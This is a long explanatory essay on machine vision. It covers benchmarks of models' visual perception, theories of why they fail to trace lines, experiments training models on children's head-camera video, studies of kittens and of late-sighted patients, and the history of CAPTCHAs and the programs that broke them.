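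Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed *MarrBench* to separate what a model sees from what its tools can compute. They named it after David Marr and arranged its 54 tasks roughly in his order, from edges through surfaces to objects. An ordinary agent can get good edges by running a standard edge detector, even if the model can't see them, so in MarrBench the model's code never has access to the picture.

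The model looks at the image through a viewing tool, which can enlarge any part and lay a numbered grid over it. The model reads positions off the grid and writes a program that draws the answer, for example the outline of every gland in a tissue sample. It can lay the drawing over the image to check and correct it. Tang and colleagues then run the program again on a machine that holds no images, and score only the resulting drawing. Everything in the drawing that depends on the image must therefore have come through the model's own vision.

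Several checks, each with its own weight, make up the score for a task. A check gives full credit up to a small error, no credit beyond a large one, and a proportional share in between:

credit = (error that earns nothing − actual error) ÷ (error that earns nothing − error that earns full credit)

If an outline earns full credit when it is off by up to 2 pixels and no credit when it is off by 10, an outline that is off by 4 earns (10 − 4) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.75. On average, checks of exact geometry carry 70% of the weight.

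Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2, and Qwen3.8-Max came next with only 37.8. Within the same tasks, all ten models scored 14 to 36 points higher on coarse checks, such as whether the right things were there at all, than on exact ones. On one tissue sample, the three leading models traced all 11 glands. Qwen3.8-Max drew 12 straight strips, which roughly matched the number of glands but showed almost nothing of their shapes, and scored 3.5.

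These losses could come from steps other than seeing. A model might see an outline well, then lose some coordinates or make a mistake in the program, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot separate these causes. They also report no human score. A person who had to type a gland's outline into a program as a list of coordinates might do badly too, so Gemini 4 Argon's score of 65.2 does not show how far it is from human vision.

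On one task, a specialist model for retinal images scored 97.5 and the best of the ten general models scored 18.8, although the specialist could read the pixels directly. The general models also scored lower on real images. Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.8 on the 40 tasks with computer-generated images but 40.8 on the 14 with real ones. The two sets contain different tasks, so realism may not be the only reason for the gap.

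The leading score has a margin of error of about nine points either way, which accounts only for the choice of tasks. Most tasks have a single picture, and each model did each task once, so the margin doesn't show how much a score would change if the model tried again. Tang and colleagues also adjusted the difficulty of the generated tasks during development so that Kimi K3 would score between 25 and 65. Its final score of 27.1 therefore partly reflects how hard they made the test.

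### One model, several scores

GPT-5.5 solved a tenth of ActiveVision in July, and GPT-6 Astra matched people on 2D spatial reasoning in September. Some of the difference is presumably due to progress between the two models. But Rasheed and colleagues also tested two models that had been evaluated on ActiveVision, and the results show that the choice of tasks matters at least as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 5.9% of ActiveVision and scored 84.2 on 2D spatial reasoning, while Fable 5 solved 3.5% and scored 79.3.

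"Counting" can refer to very different tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.5 on counting in the September study, but solved only 3 of the 25 ActiveVision items that require scanning a picture and counting. When the things to count are separate objects, a model can point to each one and add them up, and Rasheed and colleagues found that doing this with tools improved the scores. Many of the ActiveVision items instead ask for the number of enclosed regions in a network or closed loops in a tangle, where most of the task is working out where one ends and another begins.

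The form of the answer also affects scores. Kimi K3 scored 85.7% on BabyVision, where the answer is a word, a letter or a number and its code could read the picture. It scored 27.1 on MarrBench, where it had to draw the answer and its code could not read the picture. A random guess is right a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options, but only once in 720 times when six labels must be put in order. Part of the gap between a low score on ordered lists and a middling score on a partly multiple-choice test may therefore come from guessing, not from a difference in visual ability.

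This makes it less strange that a model can name a scene but fail to trace a line in it. The evidence for a rope on driftwood is spread across the picture, in the rope's colour, twisted texture and shadow. A model that misread half of this evidence could still answer "rope". To trace a route, however, it has to get every crossing right. With 15 crossings, a solver that gets each one right 99% of the time reaches the correct end about 86% of the time. At 90% per crossing, the figure falls to about 21%.

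Knowledge also helps far more with naming an object than with following its shape. The web is full of pictures of ropes labeled "rope", but nobody has written down which way this particular rope turns. A model also can't reduce the rope's path to a few rules. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra did this with the abstract games of ARC-AGI-3.

### Why a model loses the rope

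Most multimodal models handle a picture in roughly the same way. They cut it into small square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel picture becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. The language model receives these tokens once, along with the question, and then writes its reasoning and answer word by word. Researchers have blamed several parts of this process.

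Wang and colleagues suspect that models have trouble tracking lines because they process images in patches. The patches split a thin line that runs across the picture into dozens of pieces, and the model has to work out which pieces connect. Where two similar lines cross inside one patch, it could easily join the wrong ends. This explanation fits their finding that tracking was generally the models' weakest ability, but they inferred it from the scores and did not vary the patches. A more direct test would be to shift the same picture by half a patch and see whether the model traces a different route.

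Zhang and colleagues put more weight on models' failure to look at the image again. They are cautious about this because a model that receives the image only once can still attend to different tokens as it reasons, which might amount to looking again. This has to be judged from the model's behaviour, and extra reasoning helps only a little, which suggests that models mostly don't look again.

Their results on tracing don't fit this explanation very well, however. An observer who got one good look and could not look again should remember the beginning of the route and go wrong later, but the models were usually wrong within a step or two. It looks more like they read the picture poorly the first time, which rereading the same tokens would not fix.

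MarrBench provides some further evidence on whether looking again helps, because its viewing tool let models look as often as their time allowed. On a photograph of a faulty circuit board, Gemini 4 Argon took 70 views, found both defects and scored 97.8, while Claude Opus 5.5 took seven, missed a thin trace and scored 53.7. But DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged about 100 views per task, twice Gemini 4 Argon's average, and came last with 12.1. Looking again seems to help only a model that can use what it sees. Each enlarged view also spreads the same detail over more patches, so any benefit could come from overcoming coarse patches rather than from looking again.

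Chen and colleagues blame the models' reasoning in words, which they call the "verbalization bottleneck". A model loses little information when it describes a red car on a road in words, but nearly all of it when it describes the exact curve of an edge. They think this is why the models did relatively well on patterns that follow a rule one can state, such as a rotation, and badly on matching shapes. They also trained a small Qwen model on 1,400 similar puzzles, rewarding it for correct answers. This method mainly encourages longer and better-organised written reasoning. The model's overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its scores on the three other groups of puzzles improved by about six points each, while its tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. A drop that small could be chance, but tracking clearly did not improve as the other groups did.

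Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the puzzles so that image generators could mark the solution on the picture instead of answering in words. The best of the three they scored, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3%, and all three got zero on the mazes and the tangled lines. The comparison with models that answer in words is imperfect, because image generators have weaknesses of their own and only the exact reference route counted as correct. Still, drawing the answer didn't improve tracing, so some of the difficulty probably arises before a model starts to write.

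Models make other errors because they answer from what is typical rather than from the image. When shown a cat with five legs, models in Wang and colleagues' tests often answered that it had four. Earlier programs for visual question answering also gave the likely answer without using the image. The same tendency may also be why models so readily called two panels the same. It doesn't explain the errors with the rope, which has no usual route.

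In January, Chen and Wang both concluded that better basic seeing would probably require new model designs, partly because larger models did little better than smaller ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, three Qwen models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters scored 34%, 39% and 36%. In Chen and colleagues' tests on BabyVision, scores rose modestly with size, from 14.6% at 4 billion parameters to 22.2% at 235 billion.

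Qwen3.8-27B has since scored 65.7% on the same benchmark with about a ninth as many parameters as the largest of those models. Qwen says it is built on the architecture of Qwen3.5, three versions earlier. This suggests that most of the gain came from better training and the older design had more room for improvement than the January results implied.

It is less clear what the training taught. BabyVision has been public since January, and anyone can collect more puzzles of the same 22 kinds by following the published method. A model that had practised on thousands of them might improve on those kinds and little else. Testing it on new puzzles of the same kinds, much as Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, would show whether it had memorised particular items, while testing it on other kinds would show whether it had learned to see better in general. Infants follow moving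 objects within their first months without practising on puzzles, which is one reason some researchers train models on video recorded from a child's point of view.

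## Learning from a child's head camera: does perception need years of experience?

Babies learn to see from a continuous stream of sights and sounds rather than from captioned photographs, and they partly control that stream by turning their heads, grabbing things and eventually walking. In the 2012 post about the Obama photograph, Karpathy thought it almost inescapable that a computer would need something similar before it could interpret scenes as people do. It might need a body, years of "structured, temporally coherent" experience, the ability to interact with the world, and a method of active learning that he could "barely even imagine".

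The argument contains four claims that could each be true or false independently: good vision takes a great deal of data; the data should arrive in the order it does in life, with each moment following from the last; a learner has to influence what it sees; and it needs a body. Influencing what one sees and having a body are separate requirements. A program that chooses which part of a photograph to enlarge acts in a small way without a body, while a baby strapped into a car seat has a body but can't control what passes the window.

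### How much a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, who developed early convolutional networks and later led AI research at Meta, defends the claim about amount with a calculation. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out one version. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. If each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, the child has received

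16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

A large language model learned from about 10¹³ tokens of text, which comes to 2 × 10¹³ bytes at roughly 2 bytes per token. The child's total is 58 times as large, though LeCun gives the ratio as 50.

The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a newer version of the comparison, in which the child's visual input and all the text on the internet are roughly equal, at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. A person would need 400,000 years to read that much text. The formula gives this lower figure for the child if each fibre carries 1 byte a second instead of 10.

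| Rate per fibre | Child's total by age four | Against 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text | Against 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes a second | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 58 times as much | 12 times as much |
| 1 byte a second | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 6 times as much | 1.2 times as much |

Moravec's figure of ten reports a second from each fibre can give either rate. The rate is 10 bytes a second if each report takes a whole byte, or 1.25 bytes a second if each report is a plain yes or no, which takes one bit. Some estimates of what the optic nerves carry are lower still, at 1 to 10 megabits a second in total. At those rates, the child receives between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes, which is less than the text in the newer comparison.

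Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees at one moment is nearly the same as what it saw a moment before. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but considers this an advantage for self-supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict hidden parts of its data. That seems right, since the program would have nothing to learn if no part of a video could be predicted from the rest. But the comparison is still flawed because it assumes a fixed rate per fibre, so an hour of staring at the ceiling counts as much as an hour at a playground.

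A comment on the LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* raises two further objections. The first is that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people, who become intelligent with far less sensory data, as Turing had noted of Helen Keller. The second is that if the child's data include images, the model's should too. Counting images makes a large difference. DeepMind trained Flamingo partly on 1.8 billion captioned images. Even shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, they come to 3.5 × 10¹⁴ bytes, three times the child's total at the lower rate.

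For language, the gap is much clearer, and it runs the other way. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words. The language model Chinchilla was trained on about a trillion tokens, more than 16,000 times as many. So children need far less language data than machines do, but LeCun's arithmetic can't show whether they need more or less visual data.

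### Sixty-one hours of one childhood

A more direct test is to train a model on what a child saw. Many researchers use SAYCam, a set of recordings from three children who wore head-mounted cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The recordings total 221, 141 and 137 hours for the three children (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*).

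In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of recordings from one of the children, about 1% of that child's waking hours over the period. They matched 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from adults talking to the child, and tested whether a fairly ordinary neural network could learn from these alone what words refer to.

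The model has two parts. One turns a frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for an utterance. Training makes the lists similar when the frame and the utterance occurred together and dissimilar when they did not. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the formula for a later version. For each frame, the model compares its similarity to the right utterance with its similarity to all the utterances in the batch:

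share = exp(similarity to the right utterance ÷ 0.07) ÷ sum of exp(similarity to each utterance ÷ 0.07)

Suppose a frame shows a ball. Its similarity is 0.3 to "throw the ball", which someone said at the time, and 0.2 and 0.1 to two utterances from other moments. The three terms are about 73, 17 and 4, so the right utterance gets 77% of the total. Training adjusts both parts to raise this share, and also to raise the matching frame's share for each utterance. If people say "ball" more often when a ball is in view, giving the word and the object similar numbers will raise the shares, so training can link the two without anyone telling the model what a ball is.

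In the main test, the model was given a word and chose among four frames from the child's recordings. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 common words, compared with 25% for guessing. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances before training, so that they no longer matched the frames, the score fell to 26.7%. The model must therefore have learned from the match between what people said and what was in view at the time.

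For example, the model wrongly linked "hand" to sand because the adults mostly used the word while the child was playing with sand. A child can avoid this mistake by feeling the hand or noticing what the adult is pointing at.

CLIP, a model of the same general kind trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7% on this test. The comparison exaggerates how efficiently the child-trained model learned from 61 hours of video, because the test pictures came from the child's own surroundings and some were ambiguous even for CLIP. On clean pictures of 64 kinds of object against a white background, the child-trained model scored 34.7% and CLIP 99.4%. The child-trained model had learned much more about the particular balls and cribs in its videos than about balls and cribs in general.

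Vong and Lake later repeated the experiment with all three children, using speech-recognition software to transcribe the videos. On 41 words, the best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. They suspect that the third child's recordings gave worse results because the parents often talked to each other about things out of view. For the original child, training on about three and a half times as much data raised the score on the 22 words only from 56.9% (with automatic transcripts of the original videos) to 63.2%. Extra hours in the same home show many of the same objects again, so they may help less than a few hours somewhere new.

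### From a billion years to two

In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) estimated how much video a model would need to recognise objects as well as a person does. Orhan trained models on 1,301 hours of mostly head-camera video, then showed them 13 labelled examples of each ImageNet category, the number Karpathy had when he took the test himself. With five guesses per picture, the models were right about 43% of the time. Orhan set human level at 90% and extended the trend in accuracy to that point, which gave an estimate of about a million years of video with one training method and a billion years with another.

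The two answers are so far apart because accuracy rose with the logarithm of the hours of video. Each tenfold increase added roughly seven points with one method and five with the other. To gain the missing 47 points or so, the first method would need about seven tenfold increases and the second about ten, so the second would need roughly a thousand times as much video as the first.

Two years later, *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023) increased model size and image resolution as well as the amount of video. It projected that a model with 2.5 billion parameters would reach 93.6% after 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years, of continuous video. A child awake 11 hours a day would take about five years to see that much, which is no longer an unreasonable amount.

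This result assumes about 26 labelled examples per category. With Karpathy's 13, the projected score is 83.5%, short of the target. The best model that Orhan trained scored 71.4% with the larger number of examples. About three-quarters of the footage came from adults' head cameras and only a tenth from SAYCam, so the training data was not much like a child's experience. For strangely altered pictures, such as ones with unusual textures or added noise, the projected requirement rises to 14 years of experience. Still, the drop from a million years to two shows that much of the apparent need for more experience was a need for a larger model and sharper pictures.

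### Baby tests

It makes sense to evaluate models that learn from a baby's view on tests designed for young children. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted ten tasks from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of standard assessments for children up to three and a half. They trained a model from scratch on SAYCam and compared it with adults and with larger models. Some of the scores, in per cent, are below.

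| Task | Adults | GPT-5 | Child-trained model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an object facing the same way | 94.5 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 33.3 |
| Remember which of two things is new | 97.9 | 99.9 | 90.8 | 25.0 |
| Choose the picture with more objects, artificial scenes | 98.2 | 88.9 | 99.7 | 50.0 |
| Choose the picture with more objects, natural scenes | 96.4 | 86.6 | 60.5 | 50.0 |
| Count up to 12 objects | 99.1 | 69.1 | 47.3 | 8.3 |
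| Locate a named object | 87.3 | 85.2 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| Choose the picture that matches a word | 91.8 | 95.0 | 32.4 | 25.0 |

The child-trained model averaged 63.9%, against 87.6% for GPT-5 and 93.0% for the adults, and it beat the older GPT-4o at counting. But after learning from SAYCam, it had also been trained on worked examples of these tasks. On two tasks without such examples, one similar to the word task and one similar to counting, it scored little better than chance. The near-perfect scores in the table therefore owe a lot to training on these tasks. Wang and colleagues are collecting children's scores, which will take a couple of years, so there is no comparison with babies yet.

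The model also had help that babies don't get, because Wang and colleagues used other AI models to discard clips in which the speech did not match the picture. They kept only 138 of the 478 hours.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mismatch matters. They used BabyView, a newer collection with more than 860 hours of head-camera video from about thirty children, and three other datasets cut or expanded to a similar size. To measure how well the words fit the pictures, they used an existing model to score each frame's similarity to the words spoken at that moment, then shuffled the words and scored the frames again. The measure is 0 if the real and shuffled scores have the same distribution, meaning the words carry no information about the pictures, and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap.

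They then trained the same kinds of model on each dataset and tested them on words and simple grammar. Guessing scores 50%. The table gives the results for a model similar to CLIP.

| Training data | Fit between words and pictures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% |

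A model trained on fourteen times as many hours as Vong and colleagues had used was thus barely better than a coin toss. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Vong and colleagues' good result came from common words and pictures of one familiar home, while Lin and colleagues tested both rare and common words and used unfamiliar pictures, including some cartoons. Vong and colleagues' model had also done poorly on unfamiliar pictures.

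Wrong pairings alone don't explain the low score. When Lin and colleagues mismatched three-quarters of the captions on the photographs, the model still scored 61.2%, so evidently it could learn from the remaining quarter. Its score fell to chance only when they mismatched every caption. Head-camera speech seems to contain far fewer utterances that describe what is in view, and the utterances average five words, half the length of the captions. Yet children learn to talk from such speech. Lin and colleagues suggest that models may need to use cues they currently ignore, such as where people are looking or pointing, and to allow for remarks about what has just happened or is about to happen.

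### Predicting the next moment

Children also learn a lot about the physical world before they know many words. Results from head cameras are much better for this kind of learning, and they help separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its order.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a model called BabyZWM on 868 hours of BabyView without any words or labels. The model receives two frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart, with 90% of the second hidden, and has to fill in the hidden part. The visible patches don't show enough to tell what the objects look like, so the model has to take their appearance from the first frame. It can use the patches to work out how things have moved.

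Aw and colleagues then used the trained model to answer questions about pictures without training it further. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they pretend that one small patch of the cup has shifted to the right and have the model predict the resulting frame. If the model has learned that objects hold together, the rest of the cup shifts too and the table stays put. They count everything that moves with the patch as part of the cup. They estimate depth by comparing two views of a scene, since near things change position more than far ones.

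BabyZWM chose the farther of two points more than 90% of the time, and outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on human-drawn outlines, though not as well as the best one. It performed about the same on most tasks when trained on only 132 hours of video from a single child. So it seems that a good method can learn to perceive depth, motion and object outlines from a few weeks of waking life, rather than years.

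However, BabyZWM did not learn its whole method from video. Aw and colleagues wrote the procedures that shift a patch and compare the results, and they suggest that evolution might supply a baby with something equivalent. BabyZWM also did not learn names for objects, and because it used only two frames, it could not be tested on object permanence, the knowledge that a toy still exists when it rolls behind the sofa.

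The order of the recordings made no noticeable difference. The team showed the model one child's recordings just once, in order from nine months of age to thirty, shuffling clips only within windows of five minutes, thirty minutes or a day. The model did about as well as when they mixed everything together. Continuity over a fraction of a second did matter, because without it there is no motion to learn from.

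Even short-term continuity may be unnecessary for naming objects, since ImageNet consisted of unconnected photographs. One of Orhan's 2021 methods learned to tell which five-minute episode a frame came from, while the other treated every frame as a separate picture. After the full 1,301 hours, the first scored 42.6% and the second 43.7%, although the first used a larger network.

A model that predicts every pixel of a video has to predict unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, and tends to produce a blurry average. LeCun's preferred alternative, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), converts the video into a more abstract description and predicts the missing parts of that description, so it can leave out such details. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned this way from more than a million hours of internet video.

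Aw and colleagues compared the two approaches on short clips in which a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects. The released V-JEPA 2 and BabyZWM both scored close to 100% in almost all the categories. But when they used V-JEPA 2's method to train a model on BabyView, the resulting model did much worse. This is some evidence against LeCun's preference when data is scarce, though not against his reasoning. BabyZWM predicts less than half a second ahead and is given a tenth of the frame it has to predict, which removes most of the uncertainty that causes blur. Aw and colleagues expect blur to become a problem over longer periods, where abstract prediction should help most.

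### Kittens in a carousel

The classic evidence for the claim about action comes from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a drum with striped walls. Two kittens at a time were attached to opposite ends of a pivoting beam. One could walk, and its movements carried the other around in a small basket, so both saw much the same stripes go by, but only the walking kitten caused the movement.

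Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when lowered towards a table, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The kittens that had ridden in the basket generally did not do these things until they had spent two days moving about freely in the light.

To learn to move by sight, the kittens therefore needed to connect what they saw with what they did. But all three tests measured a movement. The passive kittens' eyes still followed moving objects, and the experiment did not test whether they could tell a bird from a mouse. The experiment therefore supports the claim about action much more for a robot than for a program that interprets photographs.

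Even robots may need only a modest amount of data on action. Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, along with the arms' movements. The model could then plan how to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

Action can also help less directly, by determining what a learner sees. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) tested this with recordings from 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers that included eye tracking. The part of each frame the toddler was looking at made better training data than parts cut out at random. A toddler who holds a toy close to their face and turns it around gets a large, clear view of one object from many sides.

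Head-camera models also benefit from action, although they are passive. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their model's success depended partly on the child's actions, attention and social life, since the child had pointed the camera. These experiments therefore show that a model can learn from someone else's actions, but they can't show that action is unnecessary.

### People who gained sight late

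Researchers can also test the need for early experience by studying people who missed it. Project Prakash, which the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha started in India, provides surgery for children born with cataracts and studies how they learn to see. Many are at least eight years old when they have surgery, so they have spent years moving around, making friends and using language with very little useful vision.

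In a 2011 study, Held, Sinha and colleagues had five newly sighted children feel a toy block and then choose it by sight from a pair. They were right 58% of the time, hardly better than guessing, although they could match two blocks well by sight alone or by touch alone. They had handled objects for years without knowing what the objects would look like, but they learned to connect touch with sight quickly, some within about a week.

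Other patients had trouble telling where one object ended and the next began. When shown two overlapping shapes, they tended to see each patch of colour or brightness as a separate object. They could see which parts belonged together when the shapes moved, and after some months they could often do the same with still pictures. BabyZWM also uses motion to find the outline of a cup.

The evidence from these patients suggests that continuous visual experience is valuable, but that perception does not strictly require years of it in early childhood. Some losses last, particularly in the sharpness of their vision. Their rapid progress is hard to compare with a machine's because they already knew a great deal about the world before they could see it.

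### Models with no childhood

The biggest problem for Karpathy's argument is that models trained on images and text from the internet learned to interpret many scenes without a body or childhood experience. They even outperform models trained on children's head-camera video on tests designed for babies. GPT-5 beat the child-video model by almost 24 points on Wang and colleagues' tasks, and a web-trained model scored 93.4% on the test where Lin and colleagues' BabyView models were near chance.

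One reply is that these models rely on the experience of people with bodies, who found a scene interesting, photographed it and described it. This reduces the number of examples a model needs. Vong and colleagues estimated from their experiments that one labelled picture is worth at least seven natural examples in which someone happens to say a word in the child's hearing. The reply explains well why models trained on internet data succeed, but it also implies that a machine doesn't need its own body to interpret a scene if it can get the benefits of having one from other people's descriptions.

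Another reply is that it is unfair to compare a baby's few years with a model's entire training, because evolution has already prepared the baby's brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, so evolution cannot have passed on anything like a collection of pictures. Aw and colleagues argue that it could pass on compact procedures for learning and for using what has been learned. This makes children's efficient learning less puzzling and suggests that engineers might find such procedures too, but it does not show that they have to reproduce a child's years of experience.

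Karpathy himself moved in this direction, nearly reversing his 2012 position. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that animals were a poor guide to building AI because evolution builds so much into them. A zebra can run within minutes of being born, without learning by trial and error. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet, which he called a crude substitute for evolution. Global Advisors' *Quote* reproduces his conclusion: "we're not building animals. We're building ghosts or spirits."

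The objection is weaker where a single look is not enough, as with the ropes that models failed to follow in ActiveVision. Using one look to decide where to look next is a form of action, but a model could learn it from a still picture and a tool for enlarging parts of it. The failure is therefore a reason to train models to look actively, not to give them bodies. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a related gap in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*. She says that language models already have a very good model of the world, but asks how to build a system that takes in a continuous stream, updates its understanding and acts on it.

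Some researchers would tie vision much more closely to action. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, quotes Vincent Sitzmann of MIT as saying that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away". Sitzmann expects world models, which predict how a scene will change, to solve problems without first finding objects or estimating depth. A group at Brown University (2026) answers that this may be true of simple robot tasks, but that vision also has to provide knowledge that doesn't depend on any action. For example, a biologist who uses a program to record animal behaviour in thousands of hours of video wants to know what the animals did, and the program takes no physical action.

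That distinction settles most of what remains of Karpathy's 2012 argument. A model doesn't need a body to interpret scenes. The claim about action holds for moving by sight and probably for tasks that need repeated looking. The claim about order holds only over short stretches, where order helps a model learn about motion and depth. The claim about amount is the most accurate, because current models do need enormous amounts of data to interpret a wide range of scenes. However, they have got that data from millions of people's photographs and sentences rather than from years of one person's experience.

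## CAPTCHAs and ARC puzzles: problems chosen because machines failed them

Karpathy chose the Obama photograph because explaining it takes so much knowledge. Others have picked visual problems simply because people could solve them and computers couldn't. Websites did this to keep out automated programs, and François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, did it to measure intelligence.

### A test that a computer can mark but not pass

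In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their own school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with a program of their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Yahoo soon had a more expensive version of this problem. *Up to the Challenge* (Robinson, 2002) reports that spammers' programs were signing up for hundreds of free email accounts and that other programs were advertising in chat rooms.

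Manuel Blum, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and his student Luis von Ahn proposed a test to screen out programs, called a CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Unlike in Turing's game, the judge is a computer. It picks a word, distorts the letters, adds clutter and prompts the visitor to type the word. It can check the answer because it chose the word. The visitor has to recover the word from the picture, an inverse problem that people were much better at than programs.

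Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues formalized the idea in *CAPTCHA* (2003). They defined an AI problem as a set of questions, the probability of drawing each one, and the correct answers. Some people must be able to answer with a given success rate. The problem is hard if no existing program reaches a given success rate within a given time, and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find. Hardness is therefore a matter of professional opinion, which they considered unavoidable. In their view the human brain is itself a program, so nobody can prove that no program will pass a test that people pass.

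Cryptographers accept something similar when they assume that nobody can quickly factor very large numbers. But a fast way to factor numbers would mainly be useful for breaking codes. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted CAPTCHAs to use problems whose solutions were worth having, such as identifying a painting from a photograph of it. If programs couldn't pass the test, websites could use it to tell people from programs, and if someone wrote a program that passed, they would have solved a useful AI problem. Robinson quotes von Ahn as wanting people to break the tests "because we want people to do good AI."

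A CAPTCHA can work even when the gap between people and programs is small, because it can require several passes in a row. If the best program passes 10% of the time, requiring two passes cuts its success rate to 1%, but a person who passes 90% of the time then gets through only 81% of the time. A CAPTCHA can still fail long before programs are as good as people, because a spammer's program can keep trying. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, call even a 50% success rate for machines a critical failure.

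### How long the gates held

Researchers soon broke Yahoo's CAPTCHA. In September 2002, Jitendra Malik and his student Greg Mori wrote a program that read more than 80% of its distorted words, and another that solved about 20% of a harder version with several overlapping words. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) reported success rates of 92% and 33%.

Websites switched to harder distortions, and researchers broke some of those too. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) then reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest category of Google's distorted text. Google's Shet (2014) wrote in *Are you a robot?* that such text was "no longer a dependable test". The company now judged visitors mostly by their behaviour. If it was unsure about a visitor, it might show them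 a grid of photographs and ask them to select, for example, all the cats.

Programs also improved on the grids in stages, solving about 71% of them in 2016. Google then changed the grids, but the program in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (Hossen, Tu and colleagues, 2021) still solved 83%, and the one in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) solved 100%. By then, programs were more accurate than people on many of the tests in use. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) put programs' accuracy at 85 to 100% and people's at 50 to 85%, so a correct answer had become weak evidence that the visitor was human.

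All those programs needed some preparation for the task. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used free general-purpose vision models with no training on the puzzles and passed 92.6% of 500 real sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because a session can include several puzzles. The models solved only 58% and 43.5% of single puzzles of the two main types.

### Whether the breaks advanced AI

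The theorems in von Ahn and colleagues' paper don't fully support the bet. They show only that a program that passes the test has solved the underlying problem for that set of pictures and those distortions, so it might be unable to read anything else. Von Ahn and colleagues knew this and urged researchers to look for solutions that generalise.

Malik and Mori's program came closest to what CAPTCHA's inventors had hoped for, and Blum was delighted. It used a general method of recognising objects by their shape, and Mori and Malik's project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, lists other uses of the same ideas, including finding people in images and recognising three-dimensional objects. But Malik had developed the method with another student the year before, so Yahoo's CAPTCHA did not inspire it, though it did provide a demanding test and publicity. In *Distortion Estimation Techniques in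 Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, Moy et al. got a higher score, reading 99% of the same kind of puzzle by concentrating on the distortion, but their program was a smaller advance in vision.

The 2013 result was useful, though again mostly for reasons unrelated to the CAPTCHA. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to read house numbers in street photographs so that online maps could place buildings correctly, and their system had already extracted close to 100 million of them. They then trained a similar network on distorted text to see how widely the approach applied. Solving the CAPTCHA was a by-product of work that Google funded to improve its maps.

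Plesner and colleagues' solver is the clearest example of a narrow solver. The part that sorts separate photographs can recognize only the 13 kinds of object used in the puzzles, such as buses and crosswalks. They think a good CAPTCHA marks the boundary between the smartest machine and the least smart person. At best it marks that boundary for one skill, and their program shows that a machine may need few other abilities to pass. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's models accept any word, so their success on the same grids is better evidence of general object recognition, even though they make more mistakes.

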